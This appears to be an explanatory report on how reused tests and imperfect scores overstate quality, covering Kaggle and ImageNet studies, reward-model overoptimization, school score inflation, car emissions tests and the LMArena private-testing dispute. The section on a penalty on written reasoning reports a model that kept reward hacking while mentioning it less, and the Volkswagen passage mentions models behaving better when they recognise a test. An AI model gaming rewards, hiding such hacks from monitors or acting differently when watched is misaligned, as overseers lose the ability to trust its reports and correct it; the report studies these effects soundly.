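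The program also adds noise to the threshold. The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. If an answer would have been almost equally likely with one record changed, it reveals almost nothing about that record, so a developer cannot use the answer to tailor a model to that record. The number of models that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them fail. In the coin-flip simulation, its reports stayed within about 4 points of the truth. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good predictor. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in these simulations than their proof requires.

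Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a model beats the previous record by a set margin. Suppose the record is 80% and the margin is 1 point. Models that score 60% and 80.6% both get the reply "80%". The Ladder rounds new records to the nearest multiple of the margin, so a model that scores 82.3% gets the reply "82%", which becomes the new record.

This defeats the random-answer attack, because nearly all the submissions get the same reply and the attacker cannot tell which did well by chance. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a margin of 1 point allows at most about a hundred new records, however many models people submit, and the replies together contain little information about the test. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and that no method can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.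 Earlier work showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient program can accurately score many more than $n^2$ models if each may depend on earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it does not score most of the models.

A contestant with several accounts gets a separate record for each and can learn more about the test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed to keep the Ladder's error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The situation is similar when ten teams at a company receive separate reports from the same test and share them.

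Chatbot developers also see more than scores, which violates an assumption of both methods. The cooking company's engineers read the low-scoring answers and worked out what the raters disliked, so they learned far more about the test than they could have from scores alone. To benefit from these methods, the company would need a second set of questions whose answers and ratings its engineers never read.

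### How much overfitting developers caused

Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle contest, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the final ranking another 8,400. They found little sign of overfitting across 1,785 valid submissions. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the final ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder only swapped a few places in the top ten.

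In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended this comparison to more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could see their public scores throughout a competition, but Kaggle used the final test data only once, so a large drop from the public score to the final one would have indicated overfitting. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

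By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same two image tests for almost ten years, whereas Kaggle contests last a few months. In CIFAR-10, a program sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, and in ImageNet it sorts photographs into a thousand. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the old ones, and two of the researchers did the work of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new images.

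All the models did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the rankings barely changed, as these examples from Recht and colleagues show.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
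| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy could have dropped because the models had overfitted to the old images, the new images were harder, or the researchers had drawn an unlucky sample. An unlucky sample could not explain drops this large, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about 1 point. To separate overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop more, but it dropped less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 images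 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a version of the new ImageNet test from only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracy. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which reported an earlier version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, also found no sign of overfitting to the test. However, comparing old and new models can't detect overfitting if all of them overfitted by the same amount, because neither the rankings nor the slopes would change.

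Blum and Hardt suggest that the damage was so much smaller than the worst case because many developers behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If they use a test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one, and ignore small differences, they learn little about the test's particular questions. Similarity between models probably helps too, because a hundred similar models have far fewer chances to produce a high score by luck than a hundred independent ones. In the photo contest, the best submissions came from related methods that failed on roughly the same items.

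The size of the test also matters. With 50,000 images, as in the original ImageNet test, the formula above guarantees that the scores of a hundred models fixed in advance are all within 0.9 points of the truth. With 300 questions, as in the cooking example, the guarantee is only 12 points. Hu and Tang's experiments also showed much larger exaggerations on small reused tests than on large ones.

It is unclear how much of this applies to human ratings. Photograph labels stay the same from one test to the next, so developers can gradually fit models to their quirks. A new chatbot's answers need new ratings, so some of the random error is new in each round and later models cannot build on it. In this respect, ratings should be harder to overfit than image labels.

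A company would learn less from rebuilding a rating test than Recht and colleagues learned from rebuilding ImageNet. Different tastes among the new raters or changes to the guidelines could move the scores even if the models stayed the same. The rebuilt ImageNet test moved scores by more than ten points even though it used the original instructions and objects as uncontroversial as photographs. And if the old and new raters liked flattery equally, a flattering model would do well on both tests, so rebuilding a test shows whether models have fitted its particular questions but not whether they have fitted a taste that the raters share.

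### Preparing for the task

Developers can also raise a score without learning anything about the particular questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared language models on two widely used tests, one of multiple-choice knowledge questions and one of school mathematics problems. Newer models outperformed older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material for each kind of task, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, which suggests that their developers had already given them more practice of this kind.

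The practice material did not contain the test questions, and preparing a model this way breaks no rules, but it makes scores harder to interpret. Two models can differ by several points because one has had more practice with the format, and that practice does not help a user who never asks multiple-choice questions.

The cooking company did the same when it noticed that raters liked explanations and commissioned more explanatory training answers. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would have prevented this, since one low score and a few examples were enough to suggest the idea. New questions would not reveal it either, because the model has become better at giving answers that score well on this kind of test. Whether users benefit depends on whether they share the raters' preferences.

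### Selection and training under the same imperfect score

MacDermott argued that training on a test spoils it in a way that selection does not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already compared selection with training in an experiment, though it selected answers rather than models. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgments of pairs of answers. The imitations were imperfect, as any model of human preferences is.

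The researchers then used the imitations to improve a chatbot's answers, both by best-of-n, which chooses among n answers to each prompt, and by reinforcement learning. At each stage they checked the results against the gold model.

Under both methods the gold score rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure introduced earlier of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started. Two formulas described the gain in gold score:

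$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_1 - \beta_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_2 - \beta_2 \ln d).$$

The $\alpha$ terms reflect how quickly the answers improve at first, and the $\beta$ terms reflect how quickly errors in the imitation reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha_1/2\beta_1$ and then declines. In reinforcement learning, the harmful term grows more slowly, so the chatbot has to move further before the gain peaks and starts to decline.

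The two methods therefore look quite different when compared by divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that chatbots with the same score from the imitation had similar gold scores, whether selection or training had produced them. This counts against any claim that selection is safe from Goodhart's law. A common safeguard penalises the chatbot during training for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, it led to a higher score from the imitation at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

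With a reasonable amount of computation, training can shift a chatbot's answers much further than best-of-n can. Under the formula in the previous section, best-of-n needs about 60,000 answers to every prompt to reach a divergence of 10. Training doesn't need nearly as many, because each step starts from the chatbot that the last step produced.

Choosing which model to launch is a far weaker form of selection than the one in these experiments. A chatbot that returns the best of ten answers makes a separate choice for each prompt, so over 300 prompts it can use up to about 1,000 bits of information from the scores. A company that picks one of ten models makes a single choice, which can use at most 3.3 bits. The results on overshooting are therefore a poor guide to a single launch decision.

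Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on preferences, without fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods overshoot too. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, which used the language model GPT-4 as the judge, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which judges often reward, did not stop the overshooting and may have made it worse.

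A further question is how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among the chatbot's answers, $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller term, the limit is the $\sqrt{2D}$ from the previous section. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and only about $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow to roughly $\ln(pM)$, since stopping earlier wastes some of the data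 and going further risks fitting the errors in the score.

To test the theory, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach when choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As predicted, this peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of judgments. It therefore grew very slowly, since 500 times as much data raised $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

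They also compared selection with a substitute for reinforcement learning, and the same law described both almost equally well. With the smallest reward model, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak under best-of-n and 99.1% under the substitute. But the substitute made this agreement likely, because it only reweighted the 8,192 answers that the chatbot had already written, as ideal reinforcement learning would, and changed no parameters. It could not produce an answer outside that pool, whereas MacDermott worried that training creates models that no selection process would have found.

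Aouad and colleagues also added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgments. The law still fitted well, accounting for about 95% of the variation with the smallest reward model, although a plain logarithm then fitted equally well. This is reassuring about raters' random mistakes, but it doesn't address tastes that raters share, or tastes that shift as raters leave and guidelines change. In both experiments, a single fixed model supplied the judgments and defined true quality, so a shared taste could never count as an error.

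### A penalty on written reasoning

The imperfect score in these experiments measured the quality of answers, whereas the score in MacDermott's example was a detector of bad behaviour. An accident at Google showed what training can do to such a detector. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's chain of thought as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the available checks but doesn't solve the problem.

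Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reprinted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of words related to hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training. But features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Monitoring only the words would therefore have made the penalty seem effective. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

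If the 26% increase reflects a real rise in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, a fourfold increase. The number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop was mostly a change in how much the model wrote about hacking.

This is close to what MacDermott predicted, since training removed the evidence but left the behaviour. However, it was one small run and not part of any production model. Google also did not test using the same detector only to choose among finished models.

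Selection could have the same effect, but more slowly. Suppose that ten candidates hack equally often but differ in how openly they write about it, with an average silent share of 11.2% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company picks the candidate with the fewest visible hacks, it picks the one with the highest silent share, which is expected to be 11.2 + 1.54 × 3, or about 16%. If it then builds ten new candidates from each winner and they vary as much as the first ten, the silent share reaches about 34% after five rounds and 39% after six. The spread of 3 points is only an assumption, but with it, five or six launch decisions would lead to about as much concealment as Google's training run did.

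## Score pressure in schools and vehicle testing

Test results can change what pupils learn or how cars run only through the teachers, managers and engineers who have to answer for those results. Ratings that an AI company uses only to measure its models affect the models in a similar way. Schools and carmakers are useful for comparison because researchers often have a second measure of the same quality that nobody was under much pressure to improve. When official scores rise much faster than the second measure, part of the rise probably doesn't reflect real improvement. Education researchers call this score inflation, and they call the second measure an audit test.

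### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large, poor, unnamed urban school district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labelled Test C in the study. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's median score. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

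The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average in the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 represents a month of schooling. These are the mathematics scores of the median school:

| Year | Test | Who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | District | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | District | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | District | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Researchers | 3.8 |

The official scores fell when the test changed and then recovered. On the old test, however, schools had fallen about four months behind their 1986 level. Test B had newer and harder national norms. When the researchers put both tests on norms of about the same age, the 1990 score on Test C was six months below the official score. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower.

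The results for reading were less consistent. Scores on the old test had also dropped by about four months since 1986, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

Pupils might have done worse on the researchers' test because it didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official exam. The scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month of schooling. Practice could have hidden some loss of effort, but the result suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem and that pupils had not simply memorised the questions.

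The parallel form also did not reveal the inflation, which appeared only on tests of a different design. One of these included open-ended questions and covered the same content as Test B. After adjusting for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts, the researchers found that pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics than on the official test.

This helps reconcile the school results with the reassuring ones from image recognition. The rebuilt ImageNet test was more like a parallel form, so it could show whether developers had fitted their models to particular photographs, but not whether they had fitted them to that kind of test.

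*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the evidence is thin and that the 1991 study does not identify its district or tests. Later studies named the places and the tests.

### Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate from high school. The results also affected how schools judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools.

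Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national trend, although their gains on the state test were larger still. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that these findings seemed to contradict an earlier study, also by RAND, that had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Klein and colleagues replied that the two studies addressed different questions and used different methods.

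Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' average scores on these tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88) but hardly at all with their scores on the state test (−0.07 to 0.21). In image recognition, by contrast, models kept their ranking when the test changed. The 20 schools did not represent the state, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

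The evidence on cause is better in Chicago, because the pressure began at a known time. From 1996–97, third-, sixth- and eighth-graders who failed to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils met national norms in reading, the district put the school on probation, and its staff could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared scores under this policy with the earlier trend in Chicago and with scores in other cities without such a policy.

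By 2000, Chicago's scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. Scores in the other cities had barely changed. Jacob found no comparable rise in Chicago pupils' scores on a state test that had no consequences for them. The published version of the study, Jacob (2005), limits this finding to younger pupils.

Because Chicago had used the same form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, Jacob could also compare answers to identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving. In reading, the gains were about equal across question types, but larger on the last fifth of the exam (6.7 points) than on the first fifth (3.6). Pupils were apparently keeping up their effort for longer.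 Guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains, and cheating very little.

Schools also changed who took the test and what they taught. The share of pupils in special education, many of whose scores did not count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which did not affect promotion or probation.

The same pattern appears beyond these two places. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on a new state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation within two years, but its NAEP scores did not rise at all.

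### How teachers raise scores

Koretz distinguishes the ways teachers respond to pressure. They may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, which up to a point helps pupils learn more. At the other extreme, they may cheat. Most score inflation comes from two responses between these extremes, which he calls reallocation and coaching.

Reallocation means shifting time towards material that the test emphasises. Koretz treats a test score as a weighted combination of many elements of performance, and the knowledge that people want to measure as another combination with different weights:

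$$\text{score} = \sum_i t_i \, p_i, \qquad \text{mastery} = \sum_i m_i \, p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is performance on element $i$, $t_i$ is its weight in the test and $m_i$ is its real importance. Suppose that fractions and geometry are equally important, but the test covers only fractions. A teacher who moves time from geometry to fractions might raise performance by 10 points in fractions and lower it by 6 in geometry. The score goes up by 10 points and mastery by only 2. The pupils really are better at fractions, but the score gives a false impression of how much mathematics they know.

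Coaching exploits incidental features of the test, so pupils may lack even the skills their scores appear to show. A New York test repeatedly asked seventh-graders to pick the largest of four numbers in scientific notation, such as $3 \times 10^5$. A teacher could tell pupils to choose the number with the biggest raised digit, and they would usually be right without knowing what an exponent is.

The cooking company could do either. If its raters notice explanations but rarely check oven temperatures, its engineers may spend their time on explanations and let the temperatures become less accurate. If raters tend to trust answers with numbered steps, the engineers may number the steps without organising the answers any better.

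Both responses depend on the test being predictable. Over five years in New York, 11 of the 12 eighth-grade questions on one percentages standard took one of two forms. Test makers repeat forms because similar questions cost less to write and make it easier to compare one year with the next. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) argues that the features that make tests reliable also create opportunities for coaching, and that education systems should therefore use separate tests for measuring pupils and for judging teachers. An AI company could similarly use one set of ratings to guide its engineers and a differently designed set to judge the result.

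### Laboratory and road results for cars

In Europe, carmakers must keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars below a legal limit. The manufacturers determine the official values themselves in laboratory tests (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares these values with fuel use on the road. For years it relied on a German website where drivers record their fuel purchases and mileage. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their fuel use.

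The table shows how much average emissions on the road exceeded the official values. The 33% figure comes from newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024), and the others come from *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026).

| Year of registration | Cars | Laboratory test | Road data | Excess over official value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Petrol and diesel | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
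| 2016 | Petrol and diesel | Old | Drivers' records | 37% |
| 2018 | Petrol and diesel | Old | Drivers' records | 33% |
| 2018 | Petrol and diesel | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2022 | Petrol and diesel | New | Drivers' records | 14% |
| 2021 | Petrol and diesel | New | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | Petrol and diesel | New | Fuel meters | 19% |
| 2021 | Plug-in hybrid | New | Fuel meters | 265% |
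| 2023 | Plug-in hybrid | New | Fuel meters | 401% |

The gap between official and on-road values grew from 4% to 37% under the same test, which shows that official values improved faster than on-road values. Easier driving conditions in the laboratory could explain a constant gap, but not a growing one. Traffic and driving habits may account for some of the growth, but carmakers also had fifteen years to learn what lowered the official figure.

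In 2017 Europe began replacing the old test with one closer to normal driving. The gap between official and on-road emissions shrank at once, mainly because of the new procedure, and then began to grow again. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions fell by 7.3%, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. Díaz and colleagues have since used different conversion factors and data filters, and now put the gap in drivers' records at about 11 to 12% for 2021 to 2023, but it is still rising. The fuel meters, which cover nearly eight million cars, show a larger gap with a similar upward trend, perhaps partly because the website includes few company cars.

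Plug-in hybrids do far worse because the formula for their official value assumes that they run on electricity much more of the time than they do. A February 2026 study of about a million of these cars, described in Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, found that they burned an average of 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, not far below the 7 litres of a conventional car. Carmakers could benefit from the low official emissions without tampering, simply by selling more plug-in hybrids. European rules require an adjustment to the formula in 2027.

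Carmakers could also legally improve their results on the old test. They could start it with a fully charged battery, for instance, so that the engine used less fuel to recharge it. That improved the measurement without changing the cars on sale. They could also fit technology that saved more fuel in the test than in ordinary use, such as a system that switches the engine off when the car stops, because the test included long periods of idling. In that case the test did change the cars on sale, and drivers saved fuel, though less than in the test.

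Volkswagen, by contrast, installed illegal software in its diesel cars. American regulators revealed in 2015 that the software recognised the official test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. The case concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, so it does not explain the carbon dioxide gap. The closest counterpart in AI is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, although nobody may have programmed it to do so.

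Checks on the road can limit both kinds of distortion. Independent testers in the United States had long measured cars already in use. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT told CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that this was why the gap had grown much less there than in Europe. EU law now requires the European Commission to assess whether it can use data from the fuel meters to adjust each manufacturer's official performance from 2030.

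### What the comparison can show about AI

The evidence from schools and cars supports the claim that people who see a score and are held accountable for it can change a product so that the score overstates its quality, even if nothing feeds the score back automatically. An official in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied could truthfully have said that the test only measured what pupils knew. But the size of the effect in schools or cars can't be used to estimate its size in chatbots.

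The stakes in these cases differ from those in AI evaluation. Teachers in Chicago could lose their jobs, and carmakers had to meet legal limits. But large penalties may not be necessary to create pressure, since Koretz points out that teachers in the 1991 district felt strong pressure to raise scores without the formal sanctions that came later. An AI company's staff may feel similar pressure if a launch depends on ratings.

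The company as a whole has less reason to inflate its private ratings than a school or carmaker has to inflate its official results. A carmaker can profit when a regulator accepts a misleading figure, but inflated private ratings mostly mislead the company itself. The company therefore has a motive to check the ratings against other evidence, even if the team that built the chatbot would rather not.

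AI companies can also act on results much more often. Schools usually get theirs once a year, and carmakers take years to develop a car. An AI company that tests new candidate models every few weeks could go through as many rounds in months as the 1991 district did in four years, so any distortion could build up faster.

Secrecy only partly protects an AI company's tests. Texas published its questions after each exam, and anyone can look up the official driving test, but AI companies usually keep their prompts and ratings private. Keeping them private stops outsiders from preparing for the test, but the company's own engineers can still read the guidelines and the low-scoring answers.

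A second measure is also harder to find for a chatbot than for a car, because a meter can measure fuel use but no instrument measures helpfulness. Even in schools, two tests may disagree partly because they cover different skills. In Chicago, the state test gave more weight to problem-solving than the Iowa test did, and pupils may have stopped trying on the state test once it no longer mattered. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob concluded that comparing the two tests could not settle how much of the gain was inflation.

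He also argued that a gain can be worthwhile even if it does not carry over to another test, since a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful. Chicago's scores on the state test kept rising, though no faster than before, and its weakest schools improved at problem-solving as well as computation. Columbia Business School described research on No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that extended test pressure to schools across the United States. The research found that, in nationally representative samples, the pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' gains in low-stakes tests of reading, mathematics and science.

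Emissions rules probably brought real improvements too, mostly by encouraging carmakers to sell electric cars, which produce no exhaust in the laboratory or on the road. Díaz and colleagues estimate that new cars' average on-road emissions fell by 15% between 2018 and 2023, about half the official fall of 28%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by only 1%.

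## Public leaderboards built on human votes

AI companies rarely reveal how many candidate models they tested before a launch, or how the rejected ones scored. But some of this testing happens in public on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Researchers from several universities, under the group name LMSYS, launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and its owners now call it Arena. In 2025, a dispute about these tests revealed unusually detailed figures on how companies choose among candidates.

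### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

At first the organisers used the Elo system, which adjusts both players' scores after every game. In December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, they switched to the Bradley-Terry model because it gave more stable scores. It fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Google used the same model to turn raters' preferences into a reward function. With $R$ for a model's score, the version on Arena's scale is

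$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer A 600 times. The odds in A's favour are 600 to 400, or 1.5, so A's lead is $400 \log_{10} 1.5$, or about 70 points. If voters prefer B to a third model, C, 60% of the time, then B leads C by another 70 points. The formula puts A about 140 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. Its ranks also allow for error, since a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better.

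### Private tests of unreleased models

A March 2024 policy (LMSYS, 2024) allows companies to test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 of these tests, alongside more than 400 public models. In its answers to visitors' questions, Arena explains that AI companies try many variations of a model before a release, and that votes "can directly influence which models move forward". Google could be using its raters in the same way and still truthfully say that their feedback does "not directly impact" its models.

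In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used these tests. They combined records covering 2 million comparisons and 243 public models from 42 providers. The organisers had removed private tests from the records, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, asking the models who they were and who had trained them. From the answers, they identified 64 private models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and Amazon 7.

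These counts are approximate, because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, and the researchers could not identify another 14 models. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since several worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than they expected.

Singh and colleagues described the private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and pointed to its rules of March 2024. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the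 existing rules were unclear on this.

### Luck and real gains

Cohere's researchers tried the method themselves by submitting the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different labels, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the two ranges overlapped by more than half.

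Arena objected that a difference this small was statistical noise, not evidence that the two submissions differed in quality. That is true, and it supports the researchers' point about luck. The submissions were copies of the same model, so the whole 17-point difference came from which visitors voted and what they asked. If the margins of error are the usual 95% ones, two copies should differ by about 12 points on average. A company that publishes only the higher score will therefore tend to overstate its model's quality.

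The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, that had done well on different internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped only slightly, so part of the 38-point difference may have been real. A real lead of 38 points would mean voters preferred the better version in about 55% of direct comparisons.

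To estimate the gain from testing more variants, Singh and colleagues treated each score as true appeal plus noise, as in the cooking example. They calculated that after $n$ votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They considered identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck, and variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table uses the exact expected maximum for both cases and, for the variants that differ, shows how much of the lead is real and how much is luck.

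| Variants tested | Identical variants: lead from luck | Different variants: total lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

The researchers got higher figures, 18 points for 50 identical variants and 56 for 50 different ones, because they used an upper bound on the expected maximum, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, instead of its exact value. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

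The paper also contains two inconsistent simulated gains. The main text of the revised version gives about 50 points from 20 variants, which roughly matches the upper limit, but a summary in the same version still gives about 100 points from ten variants. Ten variants would gain that much only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, three times what the researchers assumed elsewhere, so the 100-point figure is best ignored. Arena also criticised this figure and objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The scores of the two versions of Aya Vision 32B are compatible with a standard deviation of 20 points, but one pair is far too little to establish it.

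Under these assumptions, luck accounts for less than a tenth of the lead when the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues nevertheless treated the whole lead as bias in the scores, and warned that it does not vanish however many people vote. The part that remains exists because voters do prefer the chosen variant. Arena made this point in its defence, arguing that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best models "is a good thing".

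This is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, but it also implies that votes can change which model the public receives. If Meta's 27 variants had a spread of 20 points and the company had released the one with the highest score, that model would have been about 38 points more popular with voters than the average variant, without any votes being used to train it. It would have won about 55% of direct comparisons with the average variant, a modest difference in any single conversation. However, the variants may have belonged to more than one Llama 4 model, and Meta probably considered other things besides Arena scores.

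Luck matters more for the fairness of the ranking, because a company that tests many variants can overtake one that submits a single, slightly better model. But the lucky part of a score shrinks as more people vote. If one of 50 identical variants has gained 14 points by luck after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes should halve that gain.

### How the rules changed

The organisers adopted some of the critics' recommendations. In mid-2025 LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that all companies may test multiple variants before release and announced a public list of models retired from voting. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, but the organisers had listed only 47 as retired.

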